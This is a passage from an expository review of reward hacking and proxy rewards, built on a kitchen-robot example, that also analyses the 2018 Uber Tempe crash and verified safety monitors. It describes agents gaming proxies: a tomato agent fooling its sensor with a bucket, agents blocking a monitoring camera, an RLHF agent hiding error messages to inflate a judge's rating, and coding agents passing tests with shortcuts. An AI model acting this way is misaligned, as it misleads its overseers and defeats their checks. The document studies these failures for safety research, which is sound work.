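The drop from 20 to 14.1 is limited because the floors are at zero. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes the general criticism that the second theorem shows what would happen if floors were low enough, but actual floors may not be. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither x nor y can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The compactness condition holds. Optimising the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. This lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is x = y = 3, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the starting point is x = y = 2.

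Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Chipping every plate in the kitchen, for example, is only finitely bad. Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising to convergence makes things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and allows for limits on badness.

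This account fits the kitchen better. If a rack of ruined plates is worse than today's service, however slow, a robot that fully optimises its count leaves the kitchen worse off.

Both versions assume that lowering a missing attribute always frees resources for the proxy, which is sometimes false. Past a certain speed, breaking more plates might slow the robot down, because it would have to work around the fragments. It would then stop well before the number of intact plates reached its minimum. The assumption also fails for anything the robot can't affect, such as the weather next door. The results describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there.

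### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts two rewards as hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, even a pair that training would never encounter. In their example, a dishwashing agent could follow a policy that solves climate change, which has low proxy reward and enormous true value. That policy makes the rewards hackable, but no one needs to worry that the agent will miss it.

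In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimisation overshoots. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, and blended pairs of random rewards to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return ended below its peak. This figure can't be carried over to real designs, because designers don't make proxies by blending random rewards, and an omission such as chipped plates is not a random error.

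The harm a reward error does also depends on the learning algorithm. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient methods, which shift probability towards outputs with above-average reward. They find that some reward errors barely matter and others help. For example, if an agent is likely to get stuck on a mediocre output, scoring that output too low can push it towards a better one.

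An error usually does little damage if the mistaken reward is below the agent's initial average, because optimisation then doesn't make the output more likely. Chipped plates don't meet this condition, since each earns as much as an intact one and more than an empty slot in the rack. An error also does little damage if the output is very unlikely at the start, which might be the case for a robot that almost never chips plates.

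But the largest starting probability that Shang and colleagues' guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the features describing the outputs have length at most 1, the two rewards differ by up to 2, and we want the trained policies to differ by at most 0.01. After one unit of training time, the limit is about 1 in 2.2 million. After two units, it is about 1 in 49 billion. These are worst-case figures for a simplified setting with one input and exact gradients. Real training may tolerate higher starting probabilities, but the guarantee gives little reassurance about long training runs.

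### Staying close to a policy known to work

If a proxy goes wrong when the mix of states within cells changes, one remedy is to limit the change. *Correlated Proxies*, which compares the proxy with U under a base policy, turns this into a guarantee. Let r be their correlation under the base policy. For any policy that reaches only states and actions that the base policy also reaches,

(gain in U) / σ_U ≥ (1/r) [ (gain in proxy) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

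The gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often visits what the base policy rarely does. The paper's training objective is the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

Suppose the hour in the kitchen is divided into twenty slots, each long enough to rack one dish. Under careful work, 47.5% of slots end with an intact dish, 2.5% with a chipped one and 50% with none. The correlation between the proxy and U is then 0.68, which looks fairly high. Fast work fills every slot and raises the share with a chipped dish from 2.5% to 60%, so χ² is 13.7. In standard deviations, the proxy gains 1 and the penalty is 2.7. With the penalty, fast work correctly scores worse than careful work.

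This depends on measuring the visits finely enough. If the designers computed χ² from the detector's list, they would see only "dish" and "no dish". The divergence would be 1, the penalty about 0.74, and fast work would again score higher. In practice, *Correlated Proxies* estimates the divergence with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. Such a network might pick up the chips from camera images without anyone having named them, but it can't do so from the list.

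A very good base policy causes a different problem. If careful work never chipped a plate, the proxy and U would agree perfectly under the base policy, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The guarantee would also no longer hold, because fast work reaches states that the base policy never does. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) acknowledge that their own method has the same problem, since the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be in states the reference policy never reaches.

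Liu and colleagues train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which gives a tighter bound. In the kitchen example, under the bound in *Correlated Proxies*, switching to fast work loses at most about 32 an hour. Liu and colleagues' bound is 24.5, which equals the actual loss. In their experiments, the new method consistently did better in the worst case than the earlier one.

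In *Correlated Proxies*, penalising departures from the base policy gave encouraging but uneven results. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true return of −2.28 (in thousands). Unrestricted training on the proxy lowered this to −57.38, while the best penalised version reached −1.15. Training on the true reward gave −0.93, so the penalty secured most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, whose proxy leaves out political cost, the base policy scored −12.26, the best penalised version −10.24, and training on the true reward −2.65. The penalty prevented the collapse there but gave up most of the possible improvement.

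*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same standard of doing no worse than a reference policy, and notes that this standard is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. The paper proves that optimising its repaired reward meets it.

The choice of penalty also matters. Developers of language models commonly use KL divergence, which grows more slowly than χ² as a policy makes rare events more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then get arbitrarily high reward yet are no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can yield arbitrarily high utility. The reward models they measured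 looked light-tailed, though they warn that future ones may not be.

### Stopping in time

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. Karwowski and colleagues use the same picture of policies as points to explain why this can work. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both. When the path hits a face, it must turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the true return. They derive a stopping rule that provably avoids this drop. Any such rule needs an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward, and designers who have never thought of chips are likely to set that limit too low.

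Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider much more capable agents. Their baseline is the best an agent can do with no knowledge of its environment. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies still. They prove that a fully capable agent with a fixed proxy ends up below a safety threshold, which may be as high as this baseline, unless the proxy carries a large amount of information about the true reward, at least D/p. The term p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, and D grows as the results of maximising an unrelated reward get worse.

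How demanding this is depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, an unrelated reward yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind, because they think specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others or, in a second version, nothing about outcomes in other cells, but human preferences are much more regular than that.

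They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline at some level of optimisation pressure, provided the best uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out. This supports limited optimisation in principle, but doesn't identify the right level for the designers' proxy.

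Finding that level would be easier if true reward changed in a simple way as optimisation strengthened. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. In the case that concerns designers, it rises to a peak and then falls, so someone who sees it start to fall can stop, knowing that more optimisation won't bring it back up.

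Suppose the kitchen robot can reach 14 dishes an hour without extra damage, and beyond that speed the share of dishes left intact falls linearly to 40% at 20 dishes an hour. True value rises from 8.5 at 10 dishes to 11.9 at 14, then drops to 8.6 at 15, 4.8 at 16 and 0.4 at 17. The designers should stop at 14. If they went past it, they would have to notice the decline almost at once to keep most of the benefit.

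For both AI systems and public policy, Neth recommends roughly that we optimise the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether U is rising or falling, not its exact value. As Neth acknowledges, even that can be hard when value depends on things nobody measures or when the damage appears late. In the kitchen, someone has to look at the plates, because the detector's hourly count keeps rising all the way to 20.

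## Why the designer's own tests can miss the failure

Besides checking the detector's hourly count, the designers could plot the reward during training, try the robot in unfamiliar kitchens, set an alarm for dishes that land outside the rack, and prove that no bowl ever goes in a plate slot. If every check takes the detector's list as its input, the robot can pass them all while chipping plates.

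### The argument, premise by premise

Let h be a history, meaning everything that happens in an episode, and let φ(h) be the sequence of descriptions it produces. The argument is:

1. The reward depends only on φ(h).
2. Every test, metric, monitor and proof also depends only on φ(h).
3. Two histories h₁ and h₂ differ in value, but φ(h₁) = φ(h₂).
4. Therefore h₁ and h₂ earn the same reward and get the same verdict from every check.

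The conclusion follows because a check that depends only on φ(h) has the form t(φ(h)), and t gives one output for each input.

Running more of these tests doesn't help designers detect the failure. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that their robot has a fault that damages plates without changing the list. A robot with this fault passes each test exactly as often as one without it, so after a thousand passes the probability should still be 30%. The passes might be good evidence that the dishes reach the rack.

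Premise 1 holds automatically if a program computes the reward from the list. The verdicts don't depend on this premise, but it explains why nothing in training discourages the damage. If a supervisor sometimes looked at the plates and added a rating to the reward, training might remove the fault, even though the automated checks would still miss it. Premise 3 is a failure of sufficiency, applied to histories instead of single states.

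### Evaluators often know more than the reward does

Premise 2 is the easiest to make false, because cooks handle the plates, guests complain about cut lips, and somebody eventually orders replacements. A deliberate check can also take little work. If 60% of the racked plates are chipped, a random sample of five has about a 99% chance of including a chipped one.

Looking at an agent's behavior in a second way can quickly expose a problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the well-known case of an agent that learned the boat-racing video game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its average score was 20% higher than human players', although its boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. Judged by score alone, the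 agent seemed to be an excellent racer, but anyone watching the screen could tell that it wasn't racing.

Whether a failure is visible depends on the evaluation abstraction ψ, the description the evaluators use. They can't distinguish h₁ from h₂ when ψ(h₁) = ψ(h₂), whatever φ is. ψ can be useful without being more detailed than φ. A weekly count of complaints contains much less information than the detector's list, but it may rise when plates are chipped.

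Still, a team can make premise 2 true without meaning to. Once a detector is running, its list is the easiest input to use for a dashboard, an alarm or an automated test, and a proof about detected objects has to start from the same list. All of these checks miss whatever the list leaves out, even though each new one may feel like independent confirmation.

### Clues inside the description

The argument applies only to histories with identical descriptions, but bad behaviour often changes the description. The fast robot racks 20 dishes an hour, or one every three minutes, and the careful one racks 10, so their lists differ. A designer who knows that nobody can rack a dish safely in three minutes would have reason to inspect the plates.

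But the list shows only that the two robots behave differently, not that the fast one is worse. By the designers' measure, it is twice as good. They need outside knowledge, in this case about how easily plates chip, to recognize that its speed may indicate a problem.

Such clues are also unreliable. Suppose the designers respond by penalising speeds above 14 dishes an hour, the highest speed that causes no extra damage. The robot no longer has a reason to rush, but it might drop each plate the last two centimetres into the rack. If this chips plates without changing the recorded positions or the speed, even an alert designer would find nothing odd in the list.

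### A judge with one camera

Replacing the written reward with human judgment does not remove the problem, because people also judge from a limited view. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips. A neural network learned a reward that explained their choices, and an agent trained on that reward while the comparisons continued. The researchers told the judges to consider only events they saw in the clip.

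The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' simulated robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. The researchers removed these penalties because a person watching a video can't directly see torques. The change made the tasks' scores better match the judges' preferences, but a robot trained on judgments of such clips also has little incentive to avoid straining its joints.

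OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues explain that the judges had a single viewpoint. A hand in front of the object looked the same from there as a hand around it, so both earned approval, and putting the hand in front was easier to learn.

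OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. This split the cell that had merged the two positions. The post gives no figures for how often the trick appeared, so it is evidence only that this can happen. The researchers did find the problem, though, so they must have had some way of telling a real grasp from an apparent one.

### Human feedback on a partial view

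Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this kind of case into a theory. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system infers a reward from people's comparisons and then trains on it. The agent knows the full state, but the judge sees only φ(h). From this, the judge forms a belief B about what really happened and tends to prefer the history with the higher expected value. If G(h) is the true return, the system learns

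G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | φ(h)) G(h′),

where the sum runs over the histories h′ that the judge considers possible. Any two histories that look the same to the judge get the same G_obs. Write J_obs(π) for the average of G_obs under policy π, and J(π) for the average true return. With unlimited comparisons, training selects a policy that maximises J_obs.

The gap between the two averages has two parts. Overestimation is the average amount by which the judge values histories too highly, and underestimation is the average amount by which the judge values them too low. Therefore

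J_obs(π) = J(π) + overestimation − underestimation.

When training prefers a worse policy to a truly optimal one, the worse policy has a lower J but a higher J_obs, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than the optimal one partly because it increases overestimation. They call the second overjustification, where a policy gives up real value and reduces underestimation. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. They prove that at least one must occur whenever the judge's observations are a fixed function of the state and training selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one that doesn't maximise J_obs.

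In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics processors. The judge reads only a log. Drivers alone are worth 1, drivers with CUDA are worth 11, and drivers with a failed CUDA attempt are worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5 and leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The table gives the value of each policy in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure after reading that log.

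| | Stop after drivers | Try CUDA openly | Try CUDA, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% chance of success, 50% suspicion** | | | |
| True value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Value to the judge | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| **10% chance of success, 90% suspicion** | | | |
| True value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Value to the judge | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, training selects a policy that hides errors and looks 1.5 better than it is, which is called deceptive inflation. A more suspicious judge would prevent this only if their suspicion exceeded 5/6.

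In the second situation, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But stopping produces a short log, and the judge suspects that a short log hides a failure, so stopping looks very bad. Training instead selects the open attempt, which is worse than stopping but leaves no doubt about what happened. This error is called overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, training never selects stopping, however suspicious the judge is. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping because it produces either the same short log or a visible success.

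Lang and colleagues tested whether a learning algorithm could correct for the judge's limited view if it was given the judge's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four simulated settings, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two outcomes from the judge's comparisons. Even unlimited feedback could not separate them, as the invisibility argument implies.

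One way around this is to know how the agent behaves and how its environment works. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew both exactly would value each policy correctly on average, even without observing anything. They consider this unrealistic, but partial knowledge of the same kind can help. A kitchen designer who knows that the fast gripper chips 60% of plates can calculate the damage from the dish count alone. This knowledge comes from outside the list, so it also violates premise 2.

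*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the theory to agents whose evaluators observe only part of their work. It defines evaluation error as observed return minus true return (J_obs − J) and notes that an inferior policy can look optimal only if a more favourable error makes up for its lower true return. In the first CUDA situation, hiding errors lowers true return by 0.5 but raises evaluation error by 1.5.

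### Hidden performance functions

Measuring such an error requires the true return, which the judge doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues had it for standard games and robotics tasks, so they could check the trained agents against the original scores. This exposed a fault in Pong in one experiment, where a program that used the true score stood in for the human judges and made all its comparisons early in training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. For new behaviours such as backflips, there was no score, and people could only judge the agents by watching videos. The researchers acknowledge that these are the tasks where the method would be useful in practice.

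*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made this kind of check systematic with a set of small grid-based tasks, each with two functions. The agent receives the reward R but never the performance function R*, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same but something else, such as a change in the environment, makes the task hard.

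In one specification problem, an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares, and at each step every watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that appear watered, while R* is the number that actually are. If the agent steps into a bucket on the grid, it perceives every plant as watered, though the plants themselves don't change.

Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to visit every plant. If it kept circling them, about 76% would be watered at any given time, but standing in the bucket makes 100% appear watered. Standing in the bucket is therefore the best policy by R and among the worst by R*. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering, although a plot of R would have looked like successful training.

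The agent causes this misdetection itself, because the description has an entry for each plant's condition and the bucket makes it wrong. In another task in the set, the reward omits where a box ends up. The agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, but the box stands in the way. R* subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. The agents' input included the box at every step, but agents trained with either algorithm learned to ignore whether they could move it back.

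Leike and colleagues argue that designers will often give agents faulty rewards, so a safe agent should follow the intention behind its reward. Some would call this test unfair, because nothing tells the agent that the bucket doesn't really water the tomatoes, and Leike and colleagues accept that the agents had no built-in means of solving these tasks. They also point out that an agent gains reward by overcoming a robustness problem, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault, so more training can't be expected to help.

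The method has a serious limit. Outside a simulation, R* exists only implicitly, in what the designers want, and they can't compute it either. The programmers of a gridworld can write R* because they left something out of R on purpose. Their tests show how agents respond to known omissions but don't find unknown ones, and they acknowledge that an agent that passes may still have the problem.

### Recent evaluations with hidden scores

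Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text and gave them to four language models from 2025, without any training on the tasks. These are the average results for the tomato task:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
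| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, although the three lowest hidden scores are close together. A team choosing by observed reward would have picked the model that did worst at watering.

The prompts didn't include the task, so this doesn't establish that the models knowingly ignored it. Çağatan and Zhao tested how much that omission mattered in a boat race where an agent can earn reward by moving back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, but the Thinking version scored 48.42 without being told, so not knowing the goal was only part of the problem.

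Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on some of the other gridworlds. Before training, these models scored badly on both observed reward and hidden performance, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 in the boat race, while their hidden performance stayed near 0. So the gap came from training on the reward, and someone who tracked only that reward would have thought the models were improving at the task.

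A reward learned from comparisons can produce the same kind of gap. In a tomato task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the true reward counted only the first visit to each plant. The system learned from 1,800 comparisons, and in many of them the better history had more visits to tomato squares. It learned to reward every visit, and the agent settled on a single tomato square. The researchers could detect this because they had the true reward to compare with.

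Camera Dropbox is a gridworld version of the robot claw. The agent should push a single box into a hole, but it can earn more observed reward by blocking the camera that monitors it. *MONA* (2025) plots observed and true returns side by side and finds that ordinary reinforcement learning leads the agent to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the experiment and measured a hacking rate of 91.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% with MONA's training method. That method makes the agent optimise over a short horizon and adds approval from an overseer who considers long-term effects. In the reproduction, though, the approval came from an oracle that already knew which behaviour was right.

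Researchers often evaluate programming agents with held-out tests, which the agents can't read. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites SpecBench, a benchmark on which the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests grows steeply with task length. The paper's own experiments measure how many simulated users become customers, which code tests can't measure. The experiments also vary what information the evaluator receives, so researchers can test premise 2 directly.

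Other recent work builds the failure in deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) puts known exploits into text games so that a monitor can tell for certain whether an agent has used one. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapts gridworld problems to office-like tasks, such as moving a database, and leaves the safety objective out of the instructions. Both designs give clean measurements, but like the original gridworlds, they only measure failures that someone had already thought of.

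A hidden score is also an abstraction and can merge cases that differ in ways that matter. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, the agent should not avoid a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41.27, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect. It would have received the same score if it had understood the square and accepted the shutdown.

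Held-out tests have similar gaps. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code passed both the visible and held-out tests using a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The held-out tests happened to omit the inputs on which the shortcut would fail.

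## Missing categories and missed objects

In the cases so far, an agent earned reward by behaving badly. Errors in a list of objects can also cause harm when no agent gains from them. A robot may follow sensible rules and still hit something because the list was wrong.

### Four faults in a list of objects

Suppose the kitchen detector has the classes "plate", "bowl", "cup" and "person", and gives a position for each thing it finds. Its list can be wrong in four ways.

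| Fault | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No category | A lit candle stands on the table, and the detector has no class for candles | Omission |
| Missed object | The detector overlooks a glass plate | Misdetection |
| Wrong class or identity | It reports a bowl as a plate, or lists a plate that has moved as a new one | Misdetection |
| Wrong position | It places a cup 5 cm from where it stands | Misdetection |

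Even a perfect detector would leave out the candle, though the owner of the tablecloth would presumably want it watched.

The output alone often doesn't reveal which fault has occurred. If the list has no entry for a spot on the table, the spot may be empty, the detector may have missed a plate there, or the object there may not belong to any of the detector's classes. A detector might also report the candle as a cup, which adds a misdetection to the omission.

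The harm from these errors depends on how they are distributed. If the detector misses one plate in ten at random, the careful robot's hourly count falls from 10 to 9 and the fast robot's from 20 to 18, so the reward still ranks them the same way. If it misses every glass plate, the robot gets no reward for racking glass and may leave it all on the table. An error of 5 cm matters at the edge of the rack but not in the middle.

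A catch-all class such as "other" can cover missing categories, but someone still has to decide what the rest of the system should do with objects in that class, which is harder than it sounds.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, gives a timeline from the car's data.

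The driving system was hand-built, not trained on a reward, so the crash was not a case of reward hacking. The crash is useful here because the data show how errors in a list of objects affected the decisions that depended on it.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of its class. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane.

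Two rules were important. When an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. The system also assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
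| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the system changed her class, it discarded the earlier positions that could have shown this. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the system used the goal for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

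At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so she was not a missed object. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly it could build up. Even within these limits, a car at 44 mph can stop in about 42 metres. Ignoring processing delays, a correct prediction made as late as a little over two seconds before impact would have left room to stop.

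The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crossing. It could still use their measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

The crash involved more than one fault. The system had a class for pedestrians but did not assign her to it, which is a misdetection. It also treated her as a new object each time her class changed, which is an identity error. The missing goal for people crossing mid-block is closer to an omission, because even a perfect classifier would not have supplied it. The system did detect an unknown object when it used the "other" class, but it treated objects in that class as stationary.

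Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. That version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. It also contained other changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

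The crash had causes besides the software. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that a second system with its own way of detecting people could have made a large difference.

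Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, but even that many trips may reveal little about a situation that rarely occurs on them.

### A proof about detected positions

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) try to rule out accidents by mathematical proof for agents that learn from images. The designers write a safety rule over the positions of listed objects, such as "never touch an obstacle". An object detector ψ (here a perception module, not the evaluators' description) turns each image s into a list of positions ψ(s). A safety monitor checks each action the agent attempts against those positions. If the action fails, the program substitutes a random action that passes.

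The monitor comes from a computer-checked proof about a model of the agent and its surroundings. In the simplest example, a robot moves at speed v towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at rate B, and it chooses a new acceleration a at least every T seconds. If the detected distance to the obstacle is d, the monitor allows a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where ε is an allowance for position errors. This means that the robot could accelerate at a for the full T seconds and still brake in time. Suppose it is moving at 1 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and chooses ten times a second. It may then accelerate at 1 m/s² only if the obstacle is more than 41 cm away, plus ε.

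The method rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector finds the position of every listed object to within a distance ε, and the designers know an upper limit on how many there are.
2. The agent starts in a state that the rule counts as safe, and after any series of safe actions it always has another safe action available.
3. The model of how the surroundings change includes everything that can actually happen to the listed positions.
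4. The model of the agent's behaviour likewise includes everything its actions can do to them.

Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. In Theorem 1, they prove that if the assumptions hold and the monitor checks every action, safe(ψ(s)) is true in every state the agent reaches, even early in training. The proof uses an invariant, a condition on the positions that is true at the start, guarantees safety, and stays true after every permitted step. All of this reasoning is about ψ(s), the detected positions.

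Any conclusion about the real obstacle requires the first assumption. If the detected gap is greater than ε and the detector misplaces the robot and the obstacle by at most ε/2 each, the real gap must be greater than zero, so the method works well when the detected positions are wrong.

The theorem doesn't cover the other faults. A missed obstacle has no detected position, which violates the first assumption. The detector lists an object only if it assigns it a probability of at least 0.5, and the monitor checks only listed objects, so an obstacle stops restricting the agent entirely if its probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49.

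A hazard that nobody listed is a different problem, because it need not violate any of the theorem's assumptions. If the rule protects only people and the detector locates every person perfectly, the robot can still knock over the candle while all four assumptions hold and safe(ψ(s)) remains true. The theorem is still correct, but its guarantee does not cover candles.

Hunt and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. They compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the monitor. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

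| Environment | Final reward without / with monitor | Unsafe actions in training without / with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the X's and avoid the O's | 10.5 / 10.5 | 7,500 / 0 |
| Follow another car at a fixed distance | 529 / 967 | 13,983 / 0 |
| Reach a goal without hitting obstacles | 0.233 / 0.228 | 3,733 / 0 |
| Clear up messes and reach a goal | −0.25 / −0.225 | 3,819 / 0 |

In the last environment, hitting an obstacle replaces it with a random number of new messes, so an agent rewarded for clearing up messes could earn more reward by breaking obstacles. The monitor prevents this without any change to the reward, because obstacles are on its list.

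The agent receives the whole image, so it can learn about things the detector doesn't list, such as the X's it has to collect. This is an advantage over earlier methods that required a symbolic description of everything relevant to the reward.

The zeros are good evidence that the monitor works when the detector does. But the images were simple and the objects never changed size. The researchers trained the detector on images made by pasting one picture of each object at random places on a background. They also knew every hazard in advance, so these tests could not have revealed a missing category.

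Hunt and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call absolute safety with untrusted perception "epistemologically challenging", in effect saying nobody should expect it, but reply that their rules at least account for a common type of detector error. That is a fair defence, since earlier methods took exact positions from the simulator. Hunt and colleagues propose making detectors more robust next, which would reduce the number of missed objects but not add anything to the list.

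Much of the same team discusses the wider difficulty in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019). Proofs about cars and drones typically assume that the designers already have a symbolic description of the world. It is hard to define what makes a vision system correct in general, but Fulton and colleagues suggest properties that engineers could try to verify over time, such as object permanence: things don't vanish or become new things from one moment to the next. Uber's path prediction violated object permanence every time it discarded the woman's history.

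### Why a test score does not carry over to a new policy

Before relying on a detector, engineers usually measure its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled images. Let e(s) be the probability that the detector makes an error in situation s, and let d_test(s) be the share of test images that show s. The test measures the average error rate, Σ d_test(s) e(s). A robot with policy π meets situations in different proportions d_π(s), so the detector's error rate on the robot is Σ d_π(s) e(s), which can be much higher.

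Suppose the kitchen detector finds everyone who is at least a metre away and misses everyone closer. If only 1% of the people in the test images are that close, it scores 99%. A robot that learns to work beside the cooks might have 30% of its encounters at close range, and the detector would then miss 30% of the people it meets. The robot gains nothing from these errors. It has simply learned to work where the detector is bad. (An agent whose reward depends on the detector may also learn to cause errors deliberately.)

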